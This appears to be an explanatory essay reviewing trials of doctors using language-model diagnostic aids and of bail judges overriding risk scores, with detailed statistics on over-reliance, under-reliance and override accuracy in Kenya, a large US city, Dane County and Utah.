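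The physicians also had less reason to resist than they would in a clinic. They had no medical knowledge of the invented disease and no patient histories, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. They might reasonably have started by trusting the label. That trust is easier to justify in their early treatment decisions than in their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 results.

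### Planted errors and a traffic light

Other researchers insert mistakes into a real chatbot's advice to see whether doctors catch them. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% consulted it. Those whose version contained serious planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice, so the course did not fully protect them from bad advice.

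Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make doctors more careful. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians judged six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy with a red, amber or green signal. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

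The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the warnings worked only by reducing over-reliance. Favourable ratings could also have persuaded doctors to accept correct recommendations, and a single overall score can't separate the two effects. The physicians who saw warnings also received extra information from three more models. Those models may be better at detecting an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound answer than at detecting ChatGPT's natural errors, since different language models can make the same mistakes.

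### Faster, but no more accurate

News reports in September 2026 described ALLIANCE, a trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues in which diagnostic software saved doctors time without making them more accurate. The software, Prof. Valmed, is a language model certified for sale in the EU as medical software. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three rare rheumatic diseases from published case reports.

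All the physicians first answered without help, then again with either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share whose leading diagnosis was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with their usual resources. The software group took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

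Algorithm aversion is a poor explanation for this result. The software alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so copying it would not have helped. The researchers found that over-reliance was substantial and under-reliance uncommon. Physicians using the software had an average confidence of 57%, far above their accuracy. Saving almost two minutes may still be worthwhile for a hospital, provided that doctors don't assume a quick answer is final.

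Medical students did better in an earlier rheumatology trial that involved several of the ALLIANCE researchers. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also took much longer, 505 seconds per case against 287. They may have used the extra time to check the model's suggestions, although they may have been slower because they were inexperienced.

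Counting how often doctors agree with wrong AI advice can overstate their reliance on it, because doctors and AI can make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors interview simulated patients by voice, sometimes with an AI suggesting diagnoses as they talked. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Seeing the advice can explain at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even that difference could be due to chance. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%.

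### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

These trials all used written or simulated cases, but Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), studied real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool built on GPT-4o, which checked their notes and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

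An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The panel also judged whether the officer's response was justified.

| What the officer did | Alerts | Response justified | Response not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

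If the panel was right, the officers should have followed the algorithm in 92% of the cases where they overrode it outright, and these overrides caused a net loss of 196 sound decisions. Partial compliance was even more common and also usually unjustified. This is strong evidence that the officers relied too little on the algorithm in ordinary practice, though they may have had reasons they did not record in the notes, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it.

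The alerts still seem to have improved diagnoses and treatment plans. Reviewers of 2,000 consultations were more likely to find them appropriate when the officer had the tool. But patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Most patients recover from the infections and other common complaints seen at these clinics, so few had outcomes that better advice could change. Detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients, according to the medical news service Epocrates.

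### Has aversion faded?

These trials do not support the conclusion that doctors ignored early language models and now follow newer ones too readily, though their order by date might suggest it. Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues both used GPT-4 on the same cases, yet found very different benefits. Bentegeac and colleagues used the much stronger GPT-5, and the doctors in their trial still refused more than half of its useful corrections.

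The quality of the advice explains more of the contrast.

| Trial | How good the advice was | What doctors did |
|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right 77% of the time | Refused 52% of the suggestions that would have corrected them |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 92% of alerts mostly or definitely appropriate | Fully followed 19.5% of alerts |
| ALLIANCE | Right 33% of the time | Relied on it too much |
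| Vinas and colleagues | Labels had no value | Treated patients according to the labels |
| Qazi and colleagues | Three of six recommendations had planted errors | Did better with warnings |

Researchers found mostly under-reliance when the advice was good and over-reliance when it was poor. This is partly because the number of chances to make each error depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree in 100 cases, one of them is right each time, and the doctor accepts half of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is wrong in 50 cases, she rejects right advice 25 times and accepts wrong advice 25 times. If it is wrong in only ten, she rejects right advice 45 times and accepts wrong advice five times. She would seem more averse to AI in the second experiment even though her attitude had not changed. Planted errors can therefore show whether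 doctors detect mistakes, but they provide little evidence of which error is more common in practice.

To find out whether aversion is fading, researchers would have to record comparable doctors' own opinions on the same cases, then give them advice from older or newer models. Recent studies of stronger systems have mostly addressed other questions. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians and chose cheaper tests. That comparison measures the AI's performance against doctors', so it can't show how doctors would use its advice.

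Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study that did involve patients, at a single hospital and without a comparison group. Physicians supervised all the conversations. No conversation met the safety criteria the researchers had set in advance for ending a chat, but the physicians stepped in to correct or supplement up to six of them. Under this arrangement, doctors intervene only when something seems wrong. If systems like these are right in 95 of every 100 disagreements, the doctor in the example above, who accepts half of the advice that contradicts her, would reject correct advice about 47 times and accept wrong advice two or three times.

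## Bail in a large US city: overrides measured judge by judge

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would happen if a machine-learning algorithm replaced judges in choosing which defendants to jail before trial. Crime could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Violent crime could also fall, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

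The simulation assumes that the algorithm's choice is final. In a real court, a judge may reject the recommendations that would have produced the gains, or may improve on the algorithm by rejecting its bad recommendations. The simulation also depends on an estimate of how people in jail would have behaved if released, because that behavior can't be observed (the selective labels problem).

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override the tool that advised them. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

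### What the judge sees

Under the law in this city, bail judges should release most defendants while minimizing pretrial misconduct, which means missing a required court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. They may not consider guilt or punishment. Because their task is narrow, their decisions are easier to assess than the sentence in *Loomis*, where the judge also had to weigh what the offender deserved.

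The tool adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and whether he is on probation. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A fixed rule turns the scores into a recommendation. The tool recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

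The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also includes information that the tool does not use, including the defendant's race and sex, a detailed description of the charges, and whether the defendant has a home and a telephone. A pretrial services officer can add aggravating factors and, with a supervisor's approval, recommend an override. Officers recommend overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

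One example report concerns a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The tool recommended release with in-person check-ins. The officer recommended a harsher decision, citing a threat to the victim or the community, signs of mental illness, and the defendant's current pretrial release on similar charges. The tool already accounts for pretrial release, so a judge who adds that fact to the score may count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the shadows on chest X-rays.

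Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing. The defendant appears by video from the jail, the prosecutor almost never attends, and the hearing usually lasts less than five minutes. So these judges get few of the impressions, such as how a defendant behaves in court, that people often cite as a reason for keeping a human in charge.

### Overrides in both directions

Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They rejected a much larger share of its recommendations to detain than of its recommendations to release. But the tool seldom recommended detention, so harsh overrides, in which judges rejected advice to release, still outnumbered lenient ones.

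| | Tool recommended release | Tool recommended detention |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 31,992 | 5,863 |
| Overrides | 3,784 (12%) | 3,142 (54%) |
| Misconduct among the defendants released | 14% | 29% |

Some overrides in the table were not a direct choice by the judge to release or detain, because judges can also set money bail, which the tool never recommends. Angelova and colleagues count defendants who pay bail as released and those who do not as detained. Of the defendants released despite a recommendation to detain, 82% had money bail. In some of these cases, the judge may have expected the amount to keep the defendant in jail, but a relative may have paid it.

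The misconduct rates show that the tool separates riskier defendants from safer ones, but they don't show that the lenient overrides were mistakes. About 71% of the defendants judges released against the tool's advice came to court and had no new arrest. If a release that ends in misconduct is as bad as a needless detention, these releases did more good than harm. They did net harm only if such a release is more than about 2.4 times as bad. People can reasonably disagree about that ratio, and a judge who sets it lower than the tool's designers did will often override the tool even if the judge predicts misconduct just as well.

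### Separating skill from leniency

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so they don't have to choose a ratio. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask what the misconduct rate would have been if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

The table below applies this to three invented judges who see the same mix of defendants. The tool's misconduct rates are the study's estimates. Judges who always followed the tool's recommendations would release 84.5% of defendants.

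| Judge | Release rate | Misconduct among those released | Tool's misconduct at the same release rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69.4% | 13.0% | 11.5% | +1.5 points |
| Lenient | 95.1% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0 |
| Skilled | 84.5% | 12.3% | 13.8% | −1.5 points |

The strict judge has an easier task than the lenient one, because she releases fewer people and can choose only the safest defendants. Her lower misconduct rate therefore doesn't show that she is better at her job. Out of 1,000 defendants, she releases 694, and 90 of them miss court or are arrested again. The tool could have released the same number with only 80 such failures, so she is releasing some of the wrong people.

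The lenient judge overrides the tool at least 106 times in every 1,000 cases, since she releases that many more people than it recommends. She releases people in the order of their scores but accepts more risk than the tool does, and the comparison doesn't count these overrides against her. The skilled judge releases exactly as many people as the tool recommends, but swaps some of its choices for safer ones.

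This method cannot show which release rate is best, because a judge who jails far too many people will still match the tool if those she jails are the riskiest defendants.

### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Court records show the misconduct rate among defendants each judge released, but not the rate that would have resulted from following the tool, because judges jailed some of the people it would have released. The researchers used the way the court assigns cases to estimate the tool's rate.

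The court runs day and night, and about 60 judges take turns on its shifts. Defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of people once the researchers adjust for the shift, so differences in results come mainly from the judges.

If the tool released exactly those defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off, its misconduct rate would be the average for that group. The records of a judge who released the whole group would show that average directly, since nobody would be missing from them. Some judges release nearly the whole group. For each judge, the researchers plot the misconduct rate among the group members she released against the share of the group she released. They draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where its height gives the estimated misconduct rate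 for the whole group.

The estimated misconduct rate is 13.8% for defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers repeated the estimation at nine cut-offs, covering release rates from 69% to 100%, and interpolated between the results to get the tool's misconduct rate at any release rate in that range.

Each judge's result depends partly on luck, especially if the judge had few cases. In the raw data, 76% of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the tool. A statistical correction for luck raised the share to 90%, because some judges who seemed to beat the tool had probably been lucky.

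Without the near-random assignment, the researchers could only have considered the extremes, in which every detained defendant would have behaved well or every one would have misbehaved. The share of judges doing worse than the tool could then have been anything from 0% to 98%.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

At the judges' existing release rates, their decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's would have been, a difference equal to 15% of the average rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same 90% and 10% figures in its abstract.

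The researchers estimate that following the tool at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, counting missed court dates. Judges could use the same improvement to release more people instead.

This finding is stronger than Kleinberg and colleagues' in one respect, because these judges saw the tool's advice and still did worse than it would have done alone. The city had been giving judges risk scores since the mid-2000s, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their performance. But the study has no comparison group of judges without the tool, who might have done even worse. A randomized trial in Wisconsin later made that comparison.

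A simple points table outperformed the typical judge's overrides. Angelova and colleagues also built a machine-learning model of the kind that Kleinberg and colleagues had used, but it lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points on average. Replacing the points table with that model would have reduced misconduct much less than replacing the typical judge's overrides with the table's recommendations.

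### What the better judges did differently

The results for individual judges are too uncertain to identify the 10%. The researchers therefore split the judges into 43 who were at least 90% likely to be doing worse than the tool and 19 for whom this was less certain. The first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the tool's, and the second group's was 1.5 points below it, even though the second group includes some judges who probably did no better than the tool.

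Sorting judges by results always puts some in the better group by luck, but the differences between judges lasted. The researchers compared the first and second halves of each judge's cases for the 54 judges who had enough of them. Judges predicted from the first half to be one point worse than the tool were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

The better judges and the others overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants with similar scores and records. Both groups also became much less likely to release a defendant when the recommendation changed from release to detention. A court that ranked its judges by how often they accepted the tool's advice would therefore have learned almost nothing about which of them were improving on it. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree didn't predict performance either. The only significant predictor was a police background.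 Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Angelova and colleagues then tested whether the two groups of judges differed in how they used the facts that the tool also had. They trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, and estimated how much misconduct would follow if the judges always decided as their model predicted. The two models did almost equally well, and both were slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they used private information well. The other judges did worse than their model, so they would have done better by following their own usual pattern in every case.

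The records give some clues about why the judges made mistakes. In the table below, the first five rows after the comparison with the tool show differences in release between defendants who had the same score and were otherwise similar on paper.

| | Better group (19 judges) | Other group (43 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct compared with the tool | −1.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Effect of an out-of-state address on release | −3.3 points | −9.1 points |
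| Effect of having no telephone | −6.4 points | −9.6 points |
| Effect of an aggravating factor | −0.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Effect of a violent charge against an adult | −4.4 points | −2.0 points |
| Effect of being on probation or parole | −12.5 points | −14.5 points |
| Change in release rate after an unrelated violent case | +0.2 points | −5.6 points |

The weaker judges were much more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. They may have seen the address as a good reason to override the tool because someone who lives elsewhere seems likely to leave. The same judges gave too little weight to aggravating factors and violent charges, which did predict misconduct.

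These differences can explain only a small part of the gap. Only 3% of defendants had an out-of-state address. The researchers also compared the groups on 21 characteristics, so one or two apparent differences could be due to chance. Adding the private facts from the reports to their model accounted for about one of the 3.5 points by which the weaker group trailed the tool. Most of the rest seems to come from judges treating similar defendants differently for reasons that aren't in the records.

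The better group's advantage over the tool is harder to explain. Judges in both groups made most of their decisions from the reports, yet the facts researchers coded from those reports explained almost none of this advantage. Perhaps the better judges read the detailed descriptions of charges more carefully or combined facts in ways the model did not capture.

These judges may also have been better at preventing misconduct than at predicting it. For defendants with the same score, they were 9 percentage points more likely than other judges to require drug or alcohol treatment, 13 points more likely to require supervision, and 10 points less likely to set money bail. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, a judge who orders them will have less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she chooses whom to release no better than the tool would. That would be a good reason to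 keep the judge, but it wouldn't show that her overrides were wise.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight than the others did on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances when deciding whether to set money bail, and less on demographic facts such as race. This fits the idea that the judges attend to different things, but so few answered that the evidence is only suggestive.

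### After a violent case

The clearest example of a bad reason for an override is a judge's reaction to a shocking earlier case. Judges sometimes hear the case of a defendant arrested for homicide, rape or a similarly serious offence while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Angelova and colleagues tracked release decisions over the four shifts before and after a judge's first such case.

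Release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, and were back to normal by the fourth. In most of the extra detentions, the judge overrode a recommendation to release. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Misconduct among the people released barely changed, although that estimate is imprecise.

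The weaker judges accounted for the drop, while the better group did not react. The difference between the groups narrowly misses statistical significance, so it is less certain than the overall drop. But the overall drop is hard to explain as a considered response to evidence about risk, because it wore off within days or weeks and affected one group of defendants so heavily.

### Testing the assumptions

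The finding that most judges did worse than the tool holds under many changes to the method. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raises the share of judges who did worse from 90% to 98%. A more cautious version extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge for each group of defendants, then assumes the best or the worst about everyone that judge detained. Even with the assumption most favourable to the judges, 87% did worse than the tool.

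The estimated share of judges who did worse than a lottery is much less stable. The main estimate is 69%, with a standard error of 14 points. The share is 92% with the curve, 41% without the adjustment for shifts, and only 14% for defendants facing felony charges.

A lottery that released defendants at random would have the same expected misconduct rate as all defendants, whatever share it released, so comparing judges with a lottery depends heavily on the estimate of that rate, 14.7%. The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the city could lower its misconduct rate by releasing everyone, though the number of incidents would still rise because more people would be free.

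The two percentages imply that the 6,505 people whom judges detained would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. That is surprisingly low, because the tool had recommended detention for 2,721 of them, and similar defendants whom judges released had a rate of 29%. Judges may have jailed the safer half of the high-risk group, but the straight line may also be slightly too low at its far end. An error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would move the 9% by about six points. If the true average for all defendants were 16.7%, which is within the margin of error, the typical judge would do slightly better than a lottery.

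The analysis also assumes that judges were trying to do what the law requires. Some may care more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated it with different definitions of misconduct.

| What counts as misconduct | Judges doing worse than the tool | Judges doing worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date or new arrest | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court date only | 76% | 20% |
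| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrest for a violent crime only | 94% | 92% |
| All misconduct, weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

Judges did worst on violent crime, so a special concern about violence can't explain why most of them did worse than the tool. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the tool did among defendants who posed the same risk. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial equality. Within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the tool.

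These checks can't rule out every other motive. A judge might release a single mother despite her score because jail would leave her children without a carer. Many people would call this mercy, but the law in this city doesn't allow it as a reason for release, so the study would count any resulting misconduct as a failure of prediction.

Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, and about three quarters of the misconduct in this study consisted of new arrests alone. Whether people get arrested depends on where the police patrol and whom they stop, as well as on what those people do. The tool's designers chose inputs that predicted recorded misconduct, so the tool may partly reflect police practices. A judge who was better at predicting crime but worse at predicting arrests would look unskilled in this study.

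Missed court dates offer a partial check, because the police influence them less. By that measure, most judges still did worse than the tool, but four in five did better than a lottery. Policing therefore doesn't fully explain the judges' shortfall, though they did worst on the outcomes that policing affects most.

### Poor overrides without distrust

Most of these judges showed algorithm aversion, and as a result more people missed court or were arrested again. This doesn't necessarily mean that the judges distrusted the tool.

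The judges' behaviour shows that they took the tool seriously. Release rates drop by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention, although defendants on either side differ by only one point on a 30-point scale. The weaker judges may have thought the tool was good in general but believed they had noticed something important about a particular defendant. People who accept a formula can still be drawn to exceptions like Meehl's broken leg.

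Fear of blame is another possible motive. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats the algorithm's recommendation as a default and faces a penalty for departing from it. In their model, a judge may hesitate to overrule a high-risk assessment even if she thinks it is mistaken, so following the tool doesn't prove that she trusts it.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports evidence for such an effect from a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, since a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice can share the blame if the release goes badly. Judges who have just heard about a murder by someone on pretrial release may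 feel that this protection is no longer enough, and override the tool without changing their opinion of it.

The selective labels problem also keeps judges from learning when their harsh overrides are poor. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. That could teach them which private facts matter, but a judge who saw only these failures might conclude that she should have jailed more people. She would also need to hear about the many people with the same out-of-state addresses and missing telephone numbers who came back to court.

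## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomized trial of a bail risk score

Unlike the study of the large city, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes the state capital, Madison, had a comparison group of cases decided without the tool's advice. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials saw a risk score in about half of their bail hearings, chosen in effect at random. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), the trial was the first randomized field trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

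### From nine facts to a recommendation

Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions have adopted. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop it. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts drawn mainly from the criminal record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It doesn't use race or sex. The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

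A fixed rule called the Decision Making Framework turns the scores into a recommendation. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rule to fit its laws, policies and resources, so the same defendant could get a lenient recommendation in one county and a harsh one in another. In Dane County, the main choice was between a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. This choice does not fully determine who is released, because some defendants pay the bail and some with signature bonds stay in jail for other reasons, such as a request from immigration authorities to hold them.

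Court commissioners made these decisions, though the research papers call them judges. According to Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the commissioners always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes told them about the defendant's job and family, and the prosecutor sometimes added details of the incident. The commissioners therefore had information beyond the score that might justify an override.

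A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the commissioner received a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see the next number, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

### Decisions with and without the score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the early part of the trial, counting only each person's first arrest. They knew the tool's recommendation in every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it.

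In 943 cases, the commissioner did not see the score:

| | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner chose signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Commissioner chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |

In the other 948, the commissioner saw it:

| | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner chose signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
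| Commissioner chose cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Commissioners' decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it. The increase is statistically significant, but it removed less than a fifth of the disagreement. In each group, the tool's recommendation was harsher than the commissioner's decision in about 70% of the disagreements. Commissioners gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so the score changed who received them more than how many they gave.

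When commissioners had the score, they overrode 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. Override rates were similar in the large city, where most judges did worse than their tool.

### What random assignment reveals

A commissioner can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have avoided both on a signature bond (a false positive). Because of the selective labels problem, court records directly show only the first kind of error.

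Random assignment solves half of this problem. The two groups of defendants are alike on average, so about the same share of each would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, in which case the records show the good behaviour, or needless cash bail. If the first number rises by ten, the second must fall by ten, even though nobody knows how large it was to begin with:

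change in needless cash bail = −(change in signature bonds that turn out well).

The counts that Imai and colleagues published, from a slightly earlier version of the data, show how this works for new arrests.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

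With the score, 11 fewer signature bonds ended in a new arrest. Seven more ended without one, which means seven fewer cases of needless cash bail. Together, these changes amount to just under two fewer errors per 100 defendants. The same calculation gives about one more error per 100 for missed court dates and two more for violent crime. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. For new arrests, the margin of error is about seven per 100 in either direction, so these data can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

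After adjusting for the defendants' characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error for any of the three outcomes. They also found no significant evidence that commissioners were overriding the tool correctly, either when it recommended cash bail or when it recommended a signature bond.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision, which wasn't strictly true. The lawyers on both sides also had the printout, and PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing in which the presiding official called the decision "a close call" and announced a signature bond in line with the PSA. A defendant who hears this knows what the tool recommended. But the results would be wrong only if that knowledge changed how people behaved afterwards, and it is hard to see why it would have done so much.

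### Why the tool alone can only be bounded

A commissioner decided every case in the trial, so the tool's error rate has to be inferred from those cases. When the commissioner and the tool agreed, both were right or both were wrong, so the comparison between them depends on the 232 cases in which the commissioner saw the score and overrode it. The commissioner was more lenient than the tool recommended in 162 of these and harsher in 70.

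Outcomes are known for the 162 people who received lenient overrides but not for the 70 who received harsh ones. If 49 of the 162 were arrested again, the tool was right about those 49 and the commissioner was right about the other 113, a net gain of 64 correct decisions. If none of the 70 would have been arrested on a signature bond, the commissioner was wrong about all of them, and the overrides as a whole produced a net loss of six correct decisions. If all 70 would have been arrested, the overrides produced a net gain of 134. The records don't show where in that range the true figure lies.

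Sometimes the whole range falls on one side of zero. In Imai and colleagues' data, 44 of the 705 people who got signature bonds when the score was available were later arrested for a violent crime. The assumptions most favourable to the tool are that all 44 were among the 162 people with lenient overrides, and that none of the 70 people with harsh overrides would have been arrested for a violent crime on a signature bond. Under these assumptions, the commissioners would still have been right about 118 people and wrong about 114. Overriding the tool therefore did slightly more good than harm, judged by violent crime alone and with both errors counted equally.

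Ben-Michael and colleagues used both groups of defendants to calculate the narrowest ranges that their data allow. The tool alone would have required cash bail needlessly in substantially more cases than the commissioners did, without clearly reducing the number of releases that ended badly. For violent crime, its total error rate was significantly higher than the commissioners'.

The paper's introduction reports that the tool also made significantly more total errors on missed court dates, but a later analysis in the same paper finds the comparison inconclusive when both kinds of error count equally. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *PNAS*, concentrates on new arrests. On that outcome, the tool again produced more false positives, but its total error rate was significantly higher only for non-white defendants.

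The researchers also told a language model, Llama 3, to act as a Dane County judge and choose between release and cash bail using the same facts that the PSA uses. It too was harsher than the commissioners and produced substantially more needless cash bail, with no significant difference in releases that ended badly. This is weak evidence about what language models can do in court, because Llama 3 is an old model by now and had neither the police officer's account nor anything the lawyers said. They also told it to require cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that, so the result may reflect a strict threshold more than an inability to tell defendants apart.

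### When leniency looks like accuracy

The PSA may have done worse than the commissioners for a similar reason. If both errors count equally, cash bail is the right decision only for someone more likely than not to misbehave on a signature bond. Few defendants are that risky. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' data, 18% missed court, 25% were arrested again and 5% were arrested for a violent crime, yet the tool recommended cash bail for 36%. Even if that 36% had included everyone arrested for a violent crime, about six in seven of the cash bail recommendations would have been false positives for violent crime.

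The commissioners don't do well by this measure either. If only violent crime counts, giving everyone a signature bond would have been a mistake in roughly one case in 20. The commissioners required cash bail in a quarter of cases, so they almost certainly made several times as many mistakes.

Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem in the large city by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. The Dane County comparison doesn't separate leniency from skill, so the tool could have ranked defendants better than the commissioners and still scored worse because the county's rule recommended cash bail too readily. Part of the contrast between the two courts comes from this difference in scoring, since the large city's lenient overrides would look good under the Dane County method because most of those defendants stayed out of trouble.

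Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested other weights. They asked how much weight needless cash bail must get, compared with a release that ends in misconduct, before the data clearly favour a commissioner deciding without the score over the tool deciding alone.

| What counts as misconduct | Commissioner clearly better if needless cash bail is at least |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 times as bad |
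| New arrest | 1.78 times as bad |
| New violent arrest | 0.35 times as bad |

Below these levels, the data don't show whether the commissioner or the tool makes better decisions. The tool was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from one hundredth to one hundred. But many people would say that a violent crime is more than three times as bad as making someone post bail needlessly, and for them the trial leaves the question open.

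The researchers also searched for cases in which the score would be worth showing. The best simple policy they found was to show it only for defendants who had fairly high scores on both scales and were also flagged for violence. Compared with never showing it, this would reduce errors in predicting new arrests by about one per 100 cases.

### A few commissioners, and judges in Utah

Ben-Michael and colleagues write of "a judge" and pool all the decisions, though the county's reports refer to commissioners in the plural. Pooling can hide differences like those between the judges in the large city. If one Dane County commissioner made better decisions with the score and another made worse ones, the average effect could still be near zero. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the score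 in different ways, and examines how their responses change its estimated effect. Results from one county's commissioners may not hold for other courts.

Judges in Utah rejected roughly 72% of the same tool's recommendations for release without cash bail, compared with 11% in Dane County. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. In 46% of the cases where judges saw the score, they required cash bail although the tool recommended release without it. In about 6%, they did not require cash bail although the tool recommended it.

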